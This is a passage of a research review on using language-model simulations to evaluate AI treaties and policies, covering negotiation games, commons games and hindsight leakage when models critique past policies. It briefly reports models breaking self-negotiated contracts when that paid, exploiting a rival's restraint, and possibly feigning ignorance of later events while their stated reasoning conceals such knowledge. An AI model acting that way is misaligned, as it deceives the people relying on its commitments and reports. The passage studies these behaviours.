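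Cobben and colleagues also told six of the models that some institution was in place. A trusted mediator who privately advised both sides raised the average score by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In the game of Chicken, contracts increased the rate of mutual disaster from 6% to 38%, and an exchange of messages increased it to 26%. Models that learned the other side would give way often pressed on.

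That failure is relevant to treaty drafters because a promise of restraint can tempt the other side to exploit it. But these institutions existed only as sentences in a prompt. The models did not have to negotiate a contract, and no inspector checked whether they kept it. The experiment therefore measures how models respond to a description of an institution and doesn't show whether the institution would work.

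### Models playing the companies that made them

An open-source simulation of the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) has a richer world. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek play Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, and the United States and China are the states that host them. The companies compete for computing power, capital and influence. Each turn is a year and has six phases:

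1. The states' computing capacity grows, and any scheduled event happens, such as new tariffs or a partial nationalisation of computing power.
2. Each company writes out its reasoning and proposes up to two of seven actions, without knowing what the others have proposed. The actions include buying chips, lobbying the government and weakening a competitor. Companies can also send one another short messages.
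3. A jury of three models reviews the reasoning and proposals, and can send them back twice before the company loses its turn.
4. The software carries out the approved actions.
5. Another jury scores the state of the world and how well each company behaved.
6. A further jury adjusts the states' values, such as their tolerance for risk.

The designers ran dozens of three-year games. Scores for general prosperity ended higher in runs where the companies exchanged messages. A breakthrough in alignment research tended to make companies more transparent, and nationalisation tended to make them hoard resources. DeepSeek kept becoming more open and democratic than its assigned values, and the designers could not explain why. Claude improved most relative to its starting position, but no company won a dominant victory.

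The designers call these observations preliminary, and the rules account for some of them. A company's overall score includes the jury's opinion of its behaviour. Companies became more honest and held back in the race for chips when the designers gave that opinion more weight, and gathered resources when it had less. The juries consist of Claude, GPT and Gemini, so three of the four players belong to the same model families as their judges. There is also no particular reason to think Claude knows what Anthropic's executives would do.

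The simulation's biggest limitation for treaty work is that the companies always tell the truth about their actions. They also have to show their reasoning to a jury before they act, which would make a secret violation hard to plan even if the rules allowed it. The seven available actions don't include signing an agreement, inspecting a rival, breaking a promise or stealing, though teams in the human game Intelligence Rising stole one another's models or algorithms nearly every time. The designers list verifiable safety commitments and punishments for defection as future work. The simulation's three turns are also too few to show whether cooperation would last.

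In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), models play AI companies, their funders and a regulator. The company descriptions draw on the public positions of real companies but include no instructions about how to behave. The results therefore depend less on how the designer characterizes the companies and more on the model's own tendencies.

### Treaty talks that nobody has simulated

No published experiment seems to have had models negotiate an AI treaty and then act under its terms, with inspections and the chance to cheat. Several studies cover part of this.

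The paper closest to this subject is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which includes arms-control questions about whether a state should cooperate with an agreement limiting nuclear weapons. Claude was among the least forceful models in crises, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A designer therefore can't choose a model for treaty talks based on how peacefully it behaves in a war game.

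*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had models negotiate agreements in ordinary language and then carry them out. The models broke the agreements when doing so benefited them, and they left out clauses for changing circumstances. Telling them not to break their word reduced the cheating but often substantially reduced what the parties gained. This readiness to defect is useful in a simulated adversary, but negotiators that leave out contingencies would produce a weaker treaty than the one the drafters already have. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that agents did poorly when the parties were in unequal positions, as most states would be in a treaty led by the United States and China.

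Other studies include diplomacy but no inspectors. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), models play nations that send each other one short, non-binding sentence before every move. *TradeWar* (2026) tests agents in anonymised trade negotiations and rules out using the results as policy advice.

Agreement between simulated negotiators may also be weak evidence that one persuaded the other. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) had agents play organisations affected by AI policies, then replayed 121 proposals that an agent had accepted from a partner. The agent took the proposed action 5.8% of the time without the proposal, 35.5% after the partner's full argument, and 40.5% when the action was simply listed as an option. So if a simulated China accepts on-site inspections after a long exchange, the designer should check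 whether it would have accepted them as soon as they were mentioned.

Researchers have also studied AI agreements with mathematics alone. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. They found that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of acceleration outweigh the advantage of being first. Their model assumes that both countries have the same information and view of the risks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats cheating as all or nothing and assumes that an agreement collapses once anyone detects cheating, but acknowledges that real misconduct ranges from refusing a particular inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. *Agreements Have a Clock*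 (2026), a formal study of verifying restraint in AI, leaves out false findings and private monitoring.

Those omissions are the best argument for trying language models in treaty simulations. Equations handle a clean choice between complying and cheating better than any language model, but they are much less suited to an ambiguous inspection report, an excuse or a suspicious reply.

### What a test of the draft agreement would need

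In a simulation of the draft agreement on superintelligence, each government would need private information, such as a cluster of chips it hasn't declared, that the others could learn only through inspections, intelligence or a leak. Players would also need a range of ways to cheat, including stalling an inspector for three days, splitting up chips, doing small amounts of banned research and building a hidden data centre, and they should be able to invent their own.

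Simulated inspections would have to make mistakes. Suppose, to use invented rates, that inspectors visit 200 sites a year, two of which are violating the treaty. If they catch 80% of violations and wrongly accuse 5% of compliant sites, they will report about 1.6 real violations and 9.9 false ones, so only about one accusation in seven would be justified. The treaty's survival could depend on how governments respond to an accusation that is probably wrong, and on whether a government that is cheating can pass as wrongly accused.

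Ordinary software should track the chips, dates and inspection results and decide what inspectors find, because a persuasive player might sway a model adjudicator. The software would also handle most of the bookkeeping at which Qwen failed. The designer would still have to check during play that each model is following the situation correctly, for example by asking which facilities it has declared and what information its rivals have, and discard runs in which it answers incorrectly.

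Suppose the designer wants to compare a five-day deadline for answering an inquiry with a thirty-day one. If the agreement collapsed in 30% of runs under one deadline and 20% under the other, it would take about 300 runs of each to detect the difference reliably, which should be affordable. The runs would have to include several models, since the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast in the Prisoner's Dilemmas was far larger than any effect a deadline is likely to have. A clause that helps with every model is a better candidate for the treaty than one that helps with a single model, even if the collapse rates themselves don't predict how often a real treaty would collapse.

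People should play some of the same games as the models. The race study could show that GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average for the wrong reasons only by using round-by-round data that Fernández Domingos and Han had already collected from people. Their players were members of the public competing for a few pounds. A treaty simulation would instead need former negotiators, inspectors and company lawyers. A few dozen human games would be too few to compare rates of collapse, but enough to show whether people cheat in ways the models never tried.

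## Whether simulated societies can predict what a policy will do

Some researchers hope to move beyond simulated treaty games with a handful of players and simulate whole societies of companies, officials, voters and foreign governments, then add a new rule and see what happens. A ministry might then learn, before any small developers had moved, that a licensing law would drive them abroad. This hope is older than language models. Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, trace the search for universal laws of social life back to the philosopher Auguste Comte and observe that each new wave of computational methods revives it.

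### From simulated people to simulated societies

Since the 1970s, social scientists have built agent-based models, in which many simple programs follow rules and react to one another. In Thomas Schelling's model, individual preferences about neighbours could produce a segregated city. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, recount the common complaints that people don't behave like simple rule-followers and that modellers often based the rules on intuition instead of data. Language models seem to address the first complaint, because agents built on them can talk, remember and plan.

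Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue for using models in place of human research subjects. In the largest test they review, GPT-4's predictions of the results of 70 American experiments accounted for 91% of the variation in effect sizes, after an adjustment for measurement error. In another, researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans and gave a model the transcripts. The model predicted each person's survey answers 85% as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

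These are good results, but they concern individuals who respond separately. Ordinary people reached 84% on the measure used for GPT-4, so most of the effects were easy to predict, and the researchers did not report how GPT-4 did on the ones that people found hard. In a society, people also react to one another, so errors can build up. Suppose that a treaty's outcome depends on ten decisions in a row, and that a model predicts each one correctly 90% of the time. If any wrong prediction sends the simulation down a different path, it will match the real course of events through all ten decisions only 35% of the time.

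Anthis and colleagues don't claim that language models can yet simulate a society well enough to predict what a policy will do. They list five problems: simulated people are too alike, misrepresent particular groups, agree too readily, reach humanlike answers through processes unlike human ones, and may fail in unfamiliar situations. A simple game illustrates the first problem. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for, plus 20 more if they asked for exactly one less than the other. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, while models almost always choose 19 or 20. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm. They rank tests of large policy changes among the most difficult uses, because nobody can run the same experiment on people.

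*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2026) reviews 35 simulations of interacting agents. Fifteen relied solely on subjective assessments, such as whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable, and 22 relied mainly on them. Sometimes a language model made the assessment. About half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, but often one that had little bearing on the simulation's purpose. For example, showing that posts in a simulated social network read like real ones does little to show that the simulation can predict how a ranking algorithm changes what people share. For that, it needs what modellers call operational validity, meaning that its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose.

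Most of the 35 studies also drew their conclusions from a single run. Larooij and Törnberg blame this partly on cost. At June 2025 prices, they estimate that 100 agents interacting over 100 steps would cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model, so the 1,000 runs needed to vary two settings properly would cost $5,000. With the stronger GPT-4.1, each run would cost $100 and all 1,000 would cost $100,000. (The review gives $500,000, which doesn't follow from its own prices.) A government considering a treaty could easily afford that, though it is a lot for a university department.

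### Five models share a lake

Much of the research on institutions uses GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. It concerns a commons dilemma, in which everyone gains by taking more of a shared resource but all lose if it runs out. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

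1. Every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the software carries out all the catches at once.
2. The agents see what everyone caught and discuss it in ordinary language.
3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses and the fishing ends.

The game lasts at most 12 months. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so each can take 120 tons over the year. If each catches 12 tons, 40 remain and the lake recovers only to 80. The same catch in the second month leaves 20 tons, which double to 40. The agents empty the lake in the third month, and each ends up with a total of 32 tons.

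In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and two similar problems, a pasture and a polluted river. Most models emptied the lake almost at once. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 53% of runs, and adding a greedy newcomer cut that to 33%. Discussion among the agents reduced overuse by 21%. The resource also lasted longer when agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. These models are long out of date, so the scores don't show how current models would perform.

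Newer models do much better when there are enough fish. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the game where each agent needs 7 tons of fish a month to survive. In some runs, the agents could write laws as short computer programs, preview their effects and vote on them. These laws could cap catches, impose fines or expel a member. Groups without laws got through the year without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs, compared with 75% for groups with laws. Five of the eight models succeeded in every run with laws. The overall gain may still be due to chance, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made.

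Laws barely helped when there were too few fish to feed everyone. Rehm let the lake's capacity fall to 56 tons, which allowed a sustainable catch of 28 tons a month, but the five agents needed 35. Groups with laws survived without starvation in 2.5% of runs, and groups without laws never did. The agents often drafted laws that would have expelled someone in time, but voted them down.

To find out why, Rehm varied how the ballot presented one expulsion law. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the preview named who would go, and 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Most of the agents that voted on the delayed version had not simply missed the expulsion, because they mentioned it in their reasons. In a separate test with too few fish, agents voted for their own removal 91% of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time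 after one about self-interest.

A treaty drafter could conclude from this that the parties should agree on penalties early, because states might accept a harsh penalty more readily before anyone knows who will suffer it. People may well behave as the models did, but Rehm's evidence comes entirely from models, and one sentence also swung their votes by almost 90 percentage points.

GovSim can show how a change of rules affects a particular model when everything else stays the same, but it is a poor guide to which institutions suit people because the outcome depends heavily on the agents playing. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), Yuan, Fang and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed how they told the agents to reason. When the agents worked out a division of labour from their shared situation instead of predicting one another's moves, their total gain rose from 207 to 400. *Kant-Q* (2026)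 reports that a simple learning program with no language model takes the full 120 tons per agent, though only by learning a single choice that all five agents then make. Success at the fishing game is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands how communities manage fisheries.

The agents in GovSim also have equal rights, unlike the parties to a treaty led by the United States and China. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a variant in which one agent may seize whatever remains of the shared resource. This variant is a better starting point for work on treaties, although powerful states can do much more than seize a shared resource.

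### Models vote on AI laws

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) had language models make rules about AI. Each session began with one of four dilemmas in AI regulation. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a law, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. An agent whose proposal won earned 10 points. If no proposal won, every agent earned 5. Ten open models, all now old, played either in groups of five copies of the same model or in a mixed group of ten.

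| | Mixed group of ten | Five copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for own proposal | 3% to 44%, depending on the model | Up to 87% (Llama 2) |
| Returned a vote received in the previous round | 16% | 45% |
| Changed vote from one round to the next | 72% | 43% |

DeepSeek-R1 was the most successful model in the mixed group, winning 21 of 120 rounds. A quarter of the rounds produced no winner.

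Group size explains some of the voting pattern that Hota and Jokinen interpret as trust, alliances and betrayal. An agent voting at random would choose its own proposal 20% of the time in a group of five but only 10% of the time in a group of ten, and would also return another agent's vote more often in the smaller group. The study reports denser voting links among the copies, at 25% of all possible links compared with 11%, but one vote per agent produces exactly those figures in groups of five and ten if no agent votes for itself.

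The scoring also rewards deadlock. A round with a winner gives the group 10 points in total, while five agents that all vote for themselves get 25. Any agent with less than an even chance of winning does better if nobody wins, so voting for itself may be a sensible response to the scoring.

NomicLaw warns designers that a conference of copies of one model may vote very differently from a conference of different models. It provides no evidence about what an AI law would do, because the winning laws never took effect, even in the simulation.

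### Predictions compared with real AI policies

PolicyCast, by Le and colleagues, is much closer to what a policymaker needs. It contains 1,260 AI policies, including bills, regulations and national strategies, and 711 published expert analyses. A model reads a policy's title and a short summary, from which the software has removed phrases that give away the outcome. It then predicts which groups the policy will affect and whether each will gain or lose. It also predicts whether some of the bills will pass.

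A model could find every affected group by naming every possible group, or avoid false alarms by naming only the most obvious ones. F1 discourages both by combining precision, the share of named groups that are affected, with recall, the share of affected groups that the model names. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a model with 50% precision and 100% recall scores 0.67 out of 1.

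PolicyCast scores predictions of gains and losses with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for gains and for losses. In the main test, a model that always gave the more common answer would be right 64% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.39 because its F1 score for the other answer would be zero.

Le and colleagues compared three ways of using a model to assess 153 policies from 2024 or later, with 34 kinds of stakeholder, such as chipmakers and AI labs. The first was a joint prompt that asked for a neutral analyst's view of all the stakeholders at once. The second used separate agents, each of which played one stakeholder and judged only how the policy would affect it. In the third, the agents also read one another's answers and could revise their own once.

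| Macro-F1 for gains and losses | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint prompt | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Separate agents | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Separate agents, one revision | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Asking one model a single joint question outperformed the simulated society of separate agents by 0.07 to 0.12, and it also better identified who would be affected. Le and colleagues think the joint prompt helped by giving the model all the stakeholders together. It also dropped the role-play, which may have helped. Anthis and colleagues likewise suggest asking a model to predict as an expert instead of playing the person, partly because assistants are too agreeable.

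More conversation did not help. Over 20 rounds on 20 policies, Qwen2.5-72B's score fell by 0.09 when agents sent messages to parties of their choice and by 0.04 when all agents saw each other's answers. The score held steady in a debate, mainly because the agents changed only 4% of their answers.

Describing what each stakeholder does, wants and fears did not reliably improve the score either. It helped GPT-3.5 but lowered the score of DeepSeek-V3's separate agents from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding sixteen examples of earlier policies, each with its effect on a stakeholder, improved the score in eight of nine settings. For a simulation of the draft agreement on superintelligence, collecting past export controls and their effects would probably help more than describing the stakeholders in detail.

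Training on such examples worked better still. Le and colleagues used earlier policies to adjust about 0.5% of the internal numbers of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. On a test with 12 broad categories of stakeholder, it scored 0.62 for identifying who was affected and 0.85 for gains and losses. Much larger models that only received prompts scored at most 0.43 and 0.67. Six policy titles appear in both the training and the test data, which somewhat favours the trained model, and each result comes from one run. For judging effects on individual organisations, training raised the score only from 0.61 to 0.69.

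### What counts as a correct prediction

For the 34 kinds of stakeholder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the answer key from the published expert analyses. A high score therefore means that a model agrees with the analysts, who may have been wrong about what the policy would do. Two annotators who researched the policies' effects chose the same label (gain, loss, neutral or uncertain) in 72% of 90 cases, but they agreed 95% of the time when both chose gain or loss.

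Predicting whether a bill passes is a cleaner test because the outcome is on record. Le and colleagues used 99 bills, 38 of which had passed, and averaged the accuracy on passed bills with the accuracy on failed ones, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Basis for the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Text of the bill | 80% |
| Only whether it is a US federal bill | 86% |
| Text plus earlier events | 89% |
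| Several agents and a final synthesis | 96% |

A model given the text of the bill did worse than a rule based only on which legislature had it. The 96% may overstate how well simulation works, because the models behind it were trained after 64% of the bills had been decided, and their training data may have included many of the results.

The three main models, including GPT-3.5 from 2023, are old and far behind today's best. Their replies were so short that the agents had no room to reason before answering. Better models might make separate agents as accurate as a joint prompt, and this would be easy to test. But newer models were not always better within the study, as GPT-3.5 was the oldest of the three and had the highest score for gains and losses.

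### Forecasting a coalition

People who draft AI treaties want to know who would join whom, and PolicyCast is discouraging on this. Its agents proposed joint moves to named partners, and Le and colleagues checked one example against the record, involving a 2024 American programme to give researchers access to computing power. The simulated Nvidia and Microsoft each chose the other as a partner and described a joint project. In reality, both companies did take part, but they made separate commitments to the government's programme, Nvidia of $30 million and Microsoft of $20 million.

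In a simulation of the 2022 American controls on chip exports, the number of coalitions that crossed blocs depended on the instructions. The agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which linked an American party with a Chinese one. When the prompt asked agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. Each setting was run only once, but the difference is large. Whether they expect cooperation or rivalry, designers could write a reasonable-sounding prompt that produces the forecast they already believed.

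Simulated persuasion is equally hard to interpret. In the replay of accepted proposals, merely listing an action worked about as well as a partner's full pitch, and the small difference may be chance. In three longer discussions of the export controls, no agent changed its official position in ten rounds, although Qwen's agents reported moving 13 times.

Suppose a simulation of the draft agreement ends with China, India and the European Union joining an American proposal. Before drawing conclusions, the designer should remove any instruction that favours or discourages such partnerships, run the simulation again, and count the recorded decisions rather than the agents' accounts of them. If the coalition still forms with several different models, it is worth discussing with people who know the governments concerned, but the result doesn't show how likely those governments are to sign.

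### Questions that simulated societies can help with

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that researchers need to limit what they claim from social simulations built on language models, particularly because the simulated agents vary so little. For someone drafting an AI policy, how much they can claim depends mostly on whether anyone can check the result without relying on the simulation.

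A list of who might gain or lose from a policy is easy to check. Asked about the limit of 16 H100 chips, a model might name cloud companies, universities and makers of video game chips. The drafter can then call a university and ask how the limit would affect it. PolicyCast suggests getting this list from one prompt with relevant precedents, without simulating a society.

A society of simulated agents is more useful for finding bad incentives than for predicting a policy's effects. If simulated companies start renting chips to one another overnight so that none is over the limit on inspection day, the drafter can check whether the policy's text allows this. Larooij and Törnberg similarly suggest that these simulations may be most useful for exploration in the early stages of theorising.

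If the rules will govern AI agents, such as agents that negotiate over shared computing power, Rehm's method would be a good way to study how a ballot's wording affects those agents.

Simulations can't yet predict how many states would join a treaty, how long it would last or how much it would reduce the danger. Such a forecast should at least beat the simplest rule available, which PolicyCast's reading of the bill's text failed to do. For a treaty, that rule might be that each state will do what it did the last time someone asked it to accept inspections.

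## Whether past policies can be used to test the critics

Past policies seem suitable for testing language models as critics because their outcomes are already known. The tester gives a model the original text, asks for objections, and checks whether they include the flaw that later made the policy fail.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme. A model given the text today will almost certainly object that nobody can check compliance. But histories of the convention make the same point, and the model's training data include many of them. The objection is correct, but because of this hindsight contamination, it isn't evidence that the model would have raised it in 1972.

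### How the outcome gets into the answer

The simplest route is direct recall. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for economic figures, giving only the name of the indicator and the date. The model's figures for American unemployment were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before its training data ended in October 2023, and by 0.26 points for later months.

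Leakage can also be indirect, because later commentary affects which flaws a model picks out as important even if the model can't recall what happened to the policy. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of listing the risks mentioned in a company's 2007 earnings call. The transcript predates the worst of the financial crisis, but the model's training data includes later text about which risks turned out to matter. They suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. An analyst's choice of a treaty's worst flaws could easily change, unlike a word count.

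An example in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) suggests how hard it is to notice when a model's knowledge of later events affects its judgment. GPT-3.5 read a headline about Pfizer buying Allergan for $160 billion and called it bad for Allergan's shares, citing debt and the difficulty of merging the companies. When a nonsense word replaced Allergan's name, the model called the news good. The shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later. Glasserman and Lin can't prove that knowledge of the collapse affected the first answer, but nobody could rule it out from the model's explanation, which reads like ordinary analysis.

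A critic with a search tool can find a policy's outcome even if its training data did not include it. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 forecasting questions with known answers and used Google's date filter to exclude pages dated after each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave away the answer. Some sites had updated old pages, while others had put new headlines beside old articles or displayed the wrong date. Pages also gave answers away by omission. For example, one timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which showed that there had been none by 2024.

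El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions, an open model averaged 0.108 with pages that contained strong leaks and 0.242 with clean pages, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

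Even a search limited to correctly dated pages can leak knowledge of later events, because today's search engine ranks the results. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with COVID-19. A search for what people wrote about an old treaty at the time might similarly list first the one critic who turned out to be right.

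Stricter filters help but still let some later facts through. *OracleProto* (2026) found later facts in 137 of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. At that rate, a critic that reads 50 results has about an even chance of meeting a leak, if the leaks are spread evenly. The dataset of AI policies by Le and colleagues has a related weakness. In a check of 50 policies, 229 of the earlier events retained as evidence were cited to analyses published after the date of the bill. Those analyses may describe the events accurately, but their writers could choose which events to mention after seeing what happened next.

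The choice of cases can reveal the answer too. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The test includes only settled questions, and she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can deduce that she did not. Likewise, a tester who asks what is wrong with an old policy has usually picked one that failed. In a fairer test, the tester would include policies that worked and count the objections the model raises against them.

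### What a score of 80% could mean

Suppose a critic names the fatal flaw in 80 of 100 past cases. If it had memorized the outcomes of 50 cases and got all of those cases right, it named the flaw in only 30 of the other 50, or 60%. More generally, if it had memorized the outcomes of a share *m* of the cases and got all of those right, its success rate on the rest is (0.8 − *m*)/(1 − *m*).

| Share of cases remembered | Success rate on the rest |
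|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 80% | 0% |

The rate falls faster as the remembered share grows, so a small error in estimating that share matters most for famous policies. The formula assumes that a critic that remembers a case always names the right flaw. If it does so in only 90% of the remembered half, its rate on the other half is 70%. Indirect leakage has the opposite effect, since it inflates the rate even on cases the critic doesn't remember.

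A tester can estimate the share of policy outcomes a model remembers by asking it what happened to each policy. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that such a test gives only a minimum, because another prompt may lead the model to recall more. GPT-4o gave the right direction for 73% of Apple's past monthly share price movements with no context, and for 84% when the prompt included the previous two months' prices. Similarly, the full text of a treaty gives a critic far more cues for recall than the title alone.

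Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove more generally that once a model has seen an outcome, nobody can work out from its answers what it would have said otherwise, because every answer is consistent with both skill and memory. *Large Language Models* (2024), however, sets out a statistical framework for economists and argues that they can manage leakage through careful choice of model and research design. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy comes from memorisation. These approaches may help a researcher choose a suitable model or discard a contaminated result, but they don't remove the contamination from a case the model remembers.

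Testing a model on past policies can still show that it is a bad critic. A model that overlooks the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspections, even with hindsight, is unlikely to notice a similar gap in a new treaty. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on published evaluations of policies and found that they systematically failed when the result was counter-intuitive.

### Telling the model to forget

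The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010, then asked about economic growth in each quarter. When only the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained this rule, the model correctly judged whether growth had exceeded 2.5% in 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. It was right for 40% of the quarters after its training data ended, though there were only a handful of these.

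Repeating the rule in the user's message had more effect. The model then declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and answered 69% of the others correctly. This looks more like ignorance, but a model that can recall the answers but is imitating ignorance would produce the same result.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) reports a larger test with nine models and 477 forecasting questions. Of these, 201 were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after the latest. The models did much better on the earlier questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap overall, 91% for business questions, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, the topics closest to treaties.

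The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. The models did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen, so the difference probably came from leaked knowledge.

A model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether the model used knowledge of later events. Models trained to reason at length avoided mentioning later facts 98.8% of the time when told to reason step by step and ignore later events. Yet the gap between their scores on earlier and later questions was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models.

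### Disguised, recent and invented cases

A tester can hide names and dates instead. Glasserman and Lin hid company names in 129,431 news headlines and used GPT-3.5's judgements to choose simulated trades. Within the model's training period, hiding the names raised average daily returns from 0.25% to 0.31%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and a second set of headlines showed a clearer gain. Glasserman and Lin had expected returns to fall, because hiding the names removes hindsight. Apparently the model's general impressions of well-known companies hurt its trades more than hindsight helped them. A famous policy's name could similarly make a critic's judgements worse.

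Models can often identify a text even after identifying details are removed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified the company in 66% of calls by large firms and 31% of calls by small ones. Policies may be even easier to recognise. For example, a treaty that bans biological weapons without providing for inspections is recognisable as the Biological Weapons Convention, even if the tester renames its parties. Removing more detail would make a policy harder to identify, but might also remove the clause that a good objection depends on.

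Testers can rule out recall by using policies decided after the model's training ended, if they know when that was. Stated cutoff dates are unreliable. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly gave 15 November as the date of a meeting between Biden and Xi. It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a November visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff or counting from the model's release instead.

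The larger problem is a shortage of cases. Reliably telling an 80% success rate from a 60% one would take about 80 policies from before the cutoff and 80 from after it, and few AI laws or treaties will be adopted and fail while a model is still in use. Whether a bill passes is known sooner, but Le and colleagues' best score for predicting passage came from models trained after most of the bills had been decided.

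The older and newer cases also have to be comparable. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 11 models predict which level of award conference papers would receive, using saved files and no internet, for 197 papers from before the cutoff and 122 from after it. Seven models did better on the later papers, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 1.5% to 23.1%. Memory can't explain an improvement on unseen papers, so the two sets probably differed in other ways. A drop in accuracy after a cutoff could likewise have causes other than the model not knowing the outcomes.

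Invented cases with planted flaws, like those in the earlier tests of reviewers, have no real outcome for a model to remember. But only the tester's judgment establishes that the flaw is fatal, and the tester must keep the cases private, or later models may train on them. A model that spots missing inspections in an invented treaty may have learned to look for them from the Biological Weapons Convention. That is acceptable, because a critic should be able to apply an old lesson to a new text, as human lawyers do. To test more than this skill, the cases should also include flaws with no famous precedent, such as a rule that developers can evade by training an AI model in instalments.

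### Models that stop at a given year

Researchers can also train a model only on text from before a certain date. Such a model could read a policy from the following year much as someone at the time would have. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several of these models, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, which has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

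These models are still much too weak to criticise a treaty. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested their own model, TypewriterLM, and several others. The best version of TypewriterLM correctly described and dated 6.2% of 576 events from before its cutoff. Talkie-1930, a larger model, did so for 34.5% of 719. On a set of difficult school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 28%, close to chance. If a model like this missed a treaty's fatal flaw, that would be little evidence of whether a frontier model without hindsight would find it.

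A clean cutoff is also hard to achieve. *Introducing talkie* reports that descriptions of events after 1930 were harder for the model to predict than descriptions of earlier ones, as they should be. Yet Luo and colleagues note that Talkie could name the person who was American president in 1936. TypewriterLM had picked up information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act, because a library catalogue can date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began. For *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to collect Chinese books written before 1840. The first collection effectively ended in 1644 but still contained material from the twentieth century. Even after Liu redated and cleaned the books, an audit found some later text.

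### Predictions registered in advance

Paleka and colleagues describe the ideal test of a forecaster as asking about events that haven't happened yet, then waiting. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by having models estimate economic indicators before their official release. No published test seems to do the same for critics of AI treaties or laws, but one could work like this:

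1. When a government adopts a policy, several models and human experts receive the same text. Each names up to three ways it will fail, with an observable sign, a deadline and a probability for each.
2. An independent body seals the answers with a timestamp, the prompts and the model versions.
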